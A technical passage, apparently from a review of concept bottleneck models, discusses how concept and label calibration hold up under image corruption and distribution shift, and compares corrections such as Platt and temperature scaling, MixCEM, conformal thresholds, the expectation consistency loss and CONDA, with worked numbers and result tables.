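Comparing each corrupted image with its clean version shows that concept scores are unstable, but not whether they are calibrated, and these models' scores are not probabilities anyway. The order of concepts can change with little effect on calibration. If the probability of "black eye" falls from 0.97 to 0.95 and "hooked beak" stays at 0.96, the top concept changes, but both probabilities may be as accurate as before. The ECE can also be very high when the order is stable, for example if noise makes every concept harder to see but the extractor's outputs stay the same.

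The results suggest that checking labels alone would miss many changed explanations. On CIFAR-10, medium fog reduced DCBM's label accuracy only from 95% to 91%, but the top concept changed in 78% of images. Some of these changes may be harmless, for example if the new top concept means nearly the same as the old one.

**Removing unstable concepts.** Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each concept's score changes under corruption, averaged over all corruption types and severities. They removed the concepts whose scores changed most and retrained the inference layer on clean images. This raised accuracy on images corrupted at medium severity by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Keeping a random set of concepts of the same size never helped. The largest gain came on CUB with DCBM, which kept a quarter of its concepts and lost half a point of accuracy on clean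 images.

Stability is a less obvious reason to keep a concept when the goal is calibration, because a score that stays the same when a patch covers the relevant part of the bird may come from the background or the rest of the bird. DCBM's most stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and its least stable were small, thin fragments. Pruning by stability may therefore favour concepts that describe whole objects over the details that users want to check.

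### Leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that interventions on shifted images often help much less than expected in models that allow leakage. Interventions should be especially useful on these images, because a person can often still recognise a concept that the model gets wrong.

Some leakage is deliberate. If the concept list is too short to determine the label, a standard CBM is inaccurate even with perfect concepts. With only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts, it got 56% of species right, while a concept embedding model got 74%. The embedding model represents each concept by a mixture of two vectors:

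p × c⁺(x) + (1 − p) × c⁻(x)

Here p is the concept's probability, c⁺(x) is the vector for "present", and c⁻(x) is the vector for "absent". Both vectors depend on the image x, so they can carry additional information about the species.

An intervention sets p to 1 or 0 but leaves the vectors unchanged. If the photograph is noisy, c⁺(x) may therefore be unlike any input the inference layer was trained on, even after a user has corrected every concept. This problem is called leakage poisoning. In a standard CBM, the corrected values are the same constants for every image, so clean and noisy photographs of the same bird produce the same label prediction once a user has corrected all concepts.

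The test images had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The concept embedding model's concept predictions had higher entropy on noisy CUB photographs than on clean ones. Higher entropy is encouraging but does not imply good calibration. If noise reduced average confidence from 95% to 85% and concept accuracy from 95% to 70%, the model would be less certain but overconfident by 15 percentage points.

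### How MixCEM uses concept uncertainty

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use this rise in entropy to limit leakage. Their model, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a fixed part, which is the same for all images, and a residual r(x), which depends on the image:

c⁺(x) = fixed⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x)

The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The model keeps 92% of the residual at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. An uncertain concept therefore relies on its fixed vectors, and an intervention on it works as in a standard CBM.

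After training, MixCEM calibrates its concept probabilities with Platt scaling, which replaces each concept's logit z with a × z + b. The values of a and b are fitted separately for each concept on the validation data. The scaling also changes how much of the residual reaches the inference layer, so it can affect the label. For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and the share of the residual that reaches the inference layer falls from 53% to 19%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state that this step leaves concept accuracy on the validation set unchanged, but that is guaranteed only when b is zero and a is positive, because a nonzero b moves the logit at which the probability crosses 0.5.

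The validation data come from the same distribution as the training data, so Platt scaling does not guarantee calibration on noisy images. The method depends on concept predictions becoming uncertain on unfamiliar images. If noise hides a black wing and the extractor still gives "black wing" a probability of 0.99, 92% of the corrupted residual passes through. Confident errors on shifted images therefore both mislead the user and let the leakage continue.

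MixCEM's accuracy results are favourable. On the 22-concept version of CUB, with noise in 5% of pixels and no interventions, its species accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. On clean images, both were about 74% accurate. MixCEM's advantage was larger after interventions, especially on a nine-concept version of Animals with Attributes 2. It also did better than most other models when the birds in TravelingBirds appeared on unfamiliar backgrounds, although a probabilistic CBM did better there with the full concept list and no interventions.

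It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty, because MixCEM also drops residuals at random during training and its loss penalises wrong labels predicted from the fixed vectors alone. Both should make the model less dependent on leakage even if its concept probabilities are poor.

The main comparison evaluates concepts by ROC-AUC on clean images, where MixCEM scores 88% on CUB and a standard CBM 90%. ROC-AUC doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether Platt scaling worked. The noisy photographs and TravelingBirds both keep CUB's concept labels, so concept ECE could be measured on either without new annotation. Comparing ECE with and without Platt scaling would show whether calibration learned on clean photographs holds under the shift.

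## Recalibrating and adapting a model for shifted inputs

The available data determine which corrections an evaluator can use. Most evaluators have labelled images like the training data. Unlabelled images from the new setting are usually easy to collect, but concept labels for them take a lot of work to produce. Nearly all the evidence on corrections under shift comes from ordinary classifiers, which have no concept layer.

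| Data | Correction | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled clean images | Temperature scaling | Logits that are all too large or too small | One-sided errors, or errors that appear only after the shift |
| Labelled clean images | Platt scaling | The same, plus a constant over- or underestimate | Errors that appear only after the shift |
| Also unlabelled shifted images | Prevalence correction | A concept that became rarer or more common | A concept that also looks different |
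| Also unlabelled shifted images | Reweighting, expectation consistency loss | A changed mix of inputs | A changed relation between image and concept |
| Unlabelled shifted images | CONDA | Some label errors | Concept calibration, as far as anyone has measured |
| Some labelled shifted images | Platt scaling on those images | Over- and underestimates caused by the shift | Concepts that the extractor cannot tell apart |

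### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides each logit z by a number T. Platt scaling replaces z with a × z + b. In both cases, the evaluator picks the values that give the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images outside the training set. For a single yes-or-no concept, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

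A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so the model's predictions and accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes this property for classifiers in general. It also limits which errors a temperature can fix. For example, Koh and colleagues' weighted concept loss can turn a true probability of 0.1 into an output of 0.5. The logit of 0.5 is zero, so dividing it by any temperature leaves the output unchanged. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.2 gives the correct 0.1.

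The evaluator can fit one temperature for all concepts or one for each. If the logits for "black wing" are twice their correct size and those for "yellow crown" are half their correct size, the right temperatures are 2 and 0.5, and no shared value corrects both. Fitting Platt scaling separately for each of CUB's 112 concepts requires 224 parameters, which is risky for concepts with few positive examples. A reasonable compromise is to share the slope a across concepts and fit a separate offset b for each.

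Label predictions need a separate correction. For CUB, a label temperature divides the logits of all 200 species by the same number. This can make the species probabilities less overconfident, but it does not change the concept probabilities.

### Rescaled concepts change the label

In a soft CBM, the inference layer uses the concept probabilities, so rescaling them also changes the label prediction. In the warbler example, the extractor gave "primary colour: yellow" a probability of 0.3 and "yellow crown" 0.4, and the model gave yellow warbler a probability of 38%. A temperature of 2.5 raises the two concept probabilities to 0.42 and 0.46. This raises the weighted sum from −0.5 to about 0.1 and the probability of yellow warbler to 52%. Neither concept probability crosses 0.5, so concept accuracy stays the same, but the predicted species changes to yellow warbler.

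The evaluator therefore has to measure label accuracy and label ECE again after any concept correction. There are several ways to handle a label that got worse:

- **Refit the inference layer** on the corrected concept probabilities, then fit a label temperature. Each step needs images that the previous step did not use, or the last correction will look better than it is.
- **Adjust the weights.** If the layer is linear and takes logits, dividing each concept's weight by a and changing the constant term to cancel b restores the old label predictions exactly.
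- **Show users the corrected concepts but give the layer the old ones.** This preserves the label, but the displayed probabilities are no longer the numbers behind the decision.

If fixed rules map concepts to labels, there is no layer to refit. A separate temperature can still be applied to the label probabilities, but a user can then no longer derive them from the concepts. For example, the concepts may imply a 92% probability of "stop" that the temperature changes to 80%.

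If the CBM thresholds its concepts at 0.5, temperature scaling leaves the labels unchanged, but a Platt offset can still change them.

### Corrections fitted on clean images

Suppose a concept is present in 90% of clean images with an output of 0.95 and in 10% of those with an output of 0.05. A temperature of 1.34 corrects these outputs to 0.90 and 0.10. In fog, the extractor gives the same two outputs, but the concept is now present in 70% and 30% of the images, so the right temperature would be about 3.5. The temperature fitted on clean images leaves a calibration error of 0.20, compared with 0.25 without any scaling. If the new images were instead easier, so that the output of 0.95 was right 95% of the time, the same temperature would introduce an error of 0.05.

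Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* using CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to CIFAR-100 images. They fitted every correction on clean images and applied it unchanged. The table shows label ECE in percent for an ordinary image classifier. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy.

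| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.8 | 15.7 | 22.6 | 33.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.7 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 20.6 |
| Quantile-adaptive scaling | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 9.9 |

Temperature scaling barely helped even on clean images, so its weak results under corruption are not all due to the shift.

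Quantile-adaptive scaling gives each image its own temperature, a × (1 − q) + b, where q is the share of clean calibration images whose confidence was no higher than this image's. If corruption lowers every confidence, every q falls and the temperatures rise, which makes the correction stronger on corrupted images. This is a more likely explanation for the method's success than the one Chakraborty and colleagues give, which is that ranks stay stable when a shift rescales all confidences. The ranks in q change under such a shift because they compare each new image with the clean ones. An image that the model misreads with high confidence would still get the lowest temperature.

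Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared ten post-hoc corrections and five training losses. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with shifts more realistic than corruptions, such as a different mammography scanner, another hospital's tissue staining, or wildlife cameras in new places.

The most reliable approach for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the clean calibration set and then fit an ordinary temperature. About one texture image for every ten calibration images worked well in most cases. This approach did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data, and once the texture images were included, the choice of correction made no significant difference. However, adding them often worsened calibration on in-distribution images.

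Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from familiar ones, helped considerably on mammograms but made some results on tissue slides worse. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift whichever correction was used. Averaging three models also helped, but in that case it was best to scale each model first and leave out the textures. Without any post-hoc correction, a training loss that combined label smoothing with a reward for uncertain predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

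These results plausibly carry over to the label predictions of a CBM with many classes, because a CBM maps inputs to labels like an ordinary classifier. The texture method is harder to transfer to concepts, because a texture photograph belongs to none of the species but still has correct concept labels. Any confident species prediction for it is wrong, but an extractor that gives "red light" a probability of 0.01 is right, since the concept is absent. Fitting to such images would therefore not make the extractor less confident. For "striped", the texture may even be a true positive. No one seems to have tested the method on concepts.

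The closest existing test is MixCEM, which uses Platt-scaled concepts, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report its label accuracy on noisy photographs rather than its concept ECE.

### Conformal guarantees for concepts

A conformal method uses labelled calibration examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss on new examples below a preset limit. It doesn't need the model's probabilities to be calibrated, which makes it attractive when the meaning of the concept scores is doubtful.

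Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this approach to annotate training images. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for them in the image and gives each detection a confidence. The method keeps detections with a confidence of at least 1 − λ. Three losses judge the resulting set of concepts: whether they fit the image's class better than other classes, whether they cover the range of concepts proposed for the class, and whether they differ from one another. For each loss, the method picks the smallest λ for which the average over N calibration images is at most

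α − (1 − α)/N

where α is the chosen limit. With α = 0.1 and 500 images, the average must be at most 0.0982. The largest of the three λ values then keeps the expected value of every loss below its limit.

The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. The new image's loss then behaves like one more draw from the calibration losses. Fog that appears only in the new images breaks this condition. If it lowers the detector's confidence, fewer concepts pass the threshold and the losses rise, perhaps averaging 0.3 instead of 0.1. The clean calibration set would not show this increase. Weighting the calibration images to resemble the new ones can restore a guarantee, but only if the weights are correct.

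Even without a shift, this guarantee gives little information about whether the listed concepts are present. None of the three losses increases when the set grows, so they never penalize adding a false detection. A guarantee about presence would need a loss based on true concept labels. It would also be an average over images, so it could hold even if the model were always wrong about one rare concept. Conformal methods therefore don't replace measuring concept ECE.

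### Unlabelled images from the new setting

Unlabelled images show how the inputs have changed but not how often the predictions are right, so any correction based on these images needs an assumption about what stayed the same.

The simplest case is a concept that has become rarer but looks the same as before. In the earlier pedestrian example, the extractor predicted a pedestrian in 80% of the images with one and 20% of those without. If it predicts a pedestrian in 26% of the new images, the new prevalence is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, down from 0.50. The correction divides the predicted odds by nine, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2.2. Temperature scaling can't do this because it never moves a prediction across 0.5, and predictions of 0.8 have to fall below that. The prevalence estimate is wrong if the 80% or the 20% has also changed.

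Reweighting can be used when the mix of familiar inputs changes. In the earlier example, the model gave a score of 0.6 to both dusk images, where the true probability was 0.8, and rain images, where it was 0.4. If the share of rain images rises from a half to three-quarters, the evaluator gives each labelled rain image a weight of 1.5 and each dusk image a weight of 0.5. The weighted frequency is then 0.5, which is correct for the new mix.

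The weights become unstable when the new inputs were rare in the old data. Suppose 1% of 2,000 labelled images show rain, but half of the new images do. Each of the 20 rain images gets a weight of 50, and the weighted sample is only as informative as about 80 unweighted images. If the labelled data contain no rain, reweighting is impossible.

**The expectation consistency loss.** Dong and colleagues avoid these weights by turning their condition for calibration under shift into a training loss. They add a second output head to the classifier and train this head on the labelled source data to estimate the true probabilities P(Y | X). They then group source and target images by the classifier's score. Within each group, the loss is the difference between the head's average estimate on source images and its average estimate on target images, weighted by the group's share of the target images.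 The classifier trains on this loss together with the usual cross-entropy.

The table shows some of their label ECEs, in percent. Each test uses the other collections in the same benchmark as source data. TransCal relies on reweighting, and PseudoCal blends images to imitate labelled target data. The oracle trains with true target labels.

| Target images | No correction | Temperature | TransCal | PseudoCal | Consistency loss | Oracle |
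|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Photographs (PACS) | 22.3 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

A temperature fitted on source data is almost useless here. The consistency loss does much better and usually beats the alternatives, but an ECE of 21.5% on house numbers is still far too high to rely on the probabilities. Accuracy changed by no more than about two points in these tests, so the improvement comes mainly from more appropriate confidence.

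Dong and colleagues also directly compare calibration on source and target data, but the comparison is doubtful because its three source ECEs match the oracle's target ECEs exactly, including the standard deviations. One set was probably copied from the other.

The method has a version that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which would suit concepts. On house numbers, it reduced class-wise ECE from 15.8% to 5.9%. Using it in a CBM would require retraining the extractor with the original data and then refitting the inference layer. Applying it only to labels could lower label ECE while leaving the concepts as wrong as before.

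The loss also depends on the second head, which was trained only on source labels. If the head and the extractor both misclassify wet tarmac as a red light's reflection, their outputs will agree and the loss will stay low. The loss also assumes that P(Y | X) is unchanged, as does the condition it is derived from.

### CONDA

*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) adapts a deployed CBM using only unlabelled test images and some stored statistics of the original concept scores. The CBM is built on a pretrained image model such as CLIP. Each concept is a direction in that model's embedding space, and the concept score measures how far an image's embedding points in that direction.

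For each batch of new images, CONDA first guesses the labels. It uses two predictors: CLIP's comparison of the image with the class names (zero-shot prediction), and a linear classifier trained on the original embeddings. The more confident of the two supplies the guess, called a pseudo-label. Three steps follow:

1. **Align the concept scores.** CONDA adjusts the concept directions so that images with a given pseudo-label get scores similar to those of that class in the original data. A penalty discourages large changes.
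2. **Adapt the inference layer.** It retrains the layer's weights to predict the pseudo-labels, while keeping most weights near zero.
3. **Add new concepts.** It learns a few extra directions, typically five, that help predict the pseudo-labels and differ from the existing concepts. An automatic procedure then names them.

The table shows average class accuracy (%) on shifted images for two of the three kinds of CBM tested. One has named concepts, and the other discovers its concepts without annotations.

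| Shifted images | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | Named concepts, before and after | Discovered concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on swapped backgrounds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 to 60.7 | 45.0 to 61.1 |
| Cats and dogs in new surroundings | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 to 93.7 | 90.5 to 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 to 84.4 | 89.8 to 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 to 53.9 | 72.3 to 70.8 |
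| Tissue slides from another hospital | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 to 91.2 | 95.0 to 92.5 |

CONDA helped whenever the CBM was less accurate than the better of the two pseudo-label predictors, and hurt whenever it was more accurate. The third kind of CBM, the label-free one, fits this pattern on all five datasets. An evaluator should therefore compare the accuracy of the CBM and the pseudo-labels on a small labelled sample before adapting the CBM. Choi and colleagues used mild corruptions (severity 2 of 5) because they found that stronger ones made the pseudo-labels too poor to use.

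The most useful step depended on the type of shift. Aligning concept scores helped most for corruptions and tissue slides, and worked better alone than with the other two steps. For changed backgrounds, adapting only the inference layer was about as good as the full method. In the bird task, the adapted layer used land concepts as evidence for waterbirds. Three of the five new concepts in that task were feathers, wings and beak.

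None of these experiments measured concept or label calibration, and there are reasons to expect problems with both. Training on pseudo-labels rewards a model for confidence in guesses that may be wrong. If a model matched the bird pseudo-labels with 90% confidence but was right 61% of the time, its label ECE would be about 0.29.

The alignment step is a bigger concern for concepts. In the original bird images, waterbirds always appear on water. When a waterbird appears on land, the step pulls its concept scores back towards those of the original waterbirds, including a high score for water. The water score then describes the image less accurately. Choi and colleagues found that this step also reduced label accuracy on these images if it could move the concept directions freely. After adaptation, someone should check what each concept detects, even if label accuracy has improved.

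### A few concept labels from the new setting

With labelled images from the new setting, the evaluator can fit Platt scaling directly to the shifted frequencies. The evaluator then doesn't need to assume what kind of shift occurred, only that a slope and an offset can describe the error.

The number of labels depends on how much the evaluator wants to estimate. For the offset alone, its standard error is about 1/√(n × v), where n is the number of images and v is the average of p × (1 − p). A value of 0.05 for v is plausible for a concept present in 10% of images. The 95% margin for a prediction of 0.5 is then as follows:

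| Labelled images | Images with the concept | Margin at a prediction of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | ±0.21 |
| 400 | 40 | ±0.11 |
| 1,600 | 160 | ±0.05 |

Fitting the slope as well takes more labelled images. Replacing the predictions in each of ten bins with an observed frequency takes roughly 60 labelled images per bin for a margin of error of ±0.1, and most bins fill slowly.

Labelling 400 images for all 112 CUB concepts would take 44,800 judgements. An evaluator who can't collect that many can keep the slopes from the clean data and fit only new offsets, starting with the concepts that matter most to the label. Choosing images with predictions near 0.5 also reduces the labelling needed, since 80 of them give as much information about the offset as 400 random ones. Some of the labelled images should still be chosen at random, to find errors the model makes with high confidence.

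With very few positives, the fit itself can become overconfident. If all five positive images happen to score higher than all 95 negative ones, cross-entropy keeps improving as the slope grows without limit. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2)

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Here the targets become 0.86 and 0.01, so the fitted probabilities can't all run to 0 and 1. Reporting concept ECE after the correction takes a second labelled sample.

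Correcting concepts one at a time does not account for the dependence between them, so the label can still be miscalibrated. Temperature scaling the label predictions may reduce the average error, but a lasting fix requires refitting the inference layer on shifted images or using a model that represents the dependence, such as a stochastic CBM.

Separate corrections lower confidence in a confused concept, such as the swapped red lights and pedestrians in the driving example, but they can't restore its meaning. Ensembles and diffusion models trained without concept labels have the same limit.

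A few concept labels can correct more errors if the correction for each concept uses all of the extractor's outputs. In the swapped model, the output named "pedestrian" is 1 exactly when a red light is present, and the output named "red light" is 1 exactly when a pedestrian is present. A small classifier that predicts each true concept from both outputs would learn this swap from a handful of examples of each kind. Feeding its predictions to the emergency rule would raise label accuracy from 60% to 100%. This works because the outputs still distinguish the two hazards, even though their names are swapped. If the extractor gave the same outputs for a red light and a pedestrian, no function of those outputs could separate them, and the extractor would need training on concept labels.
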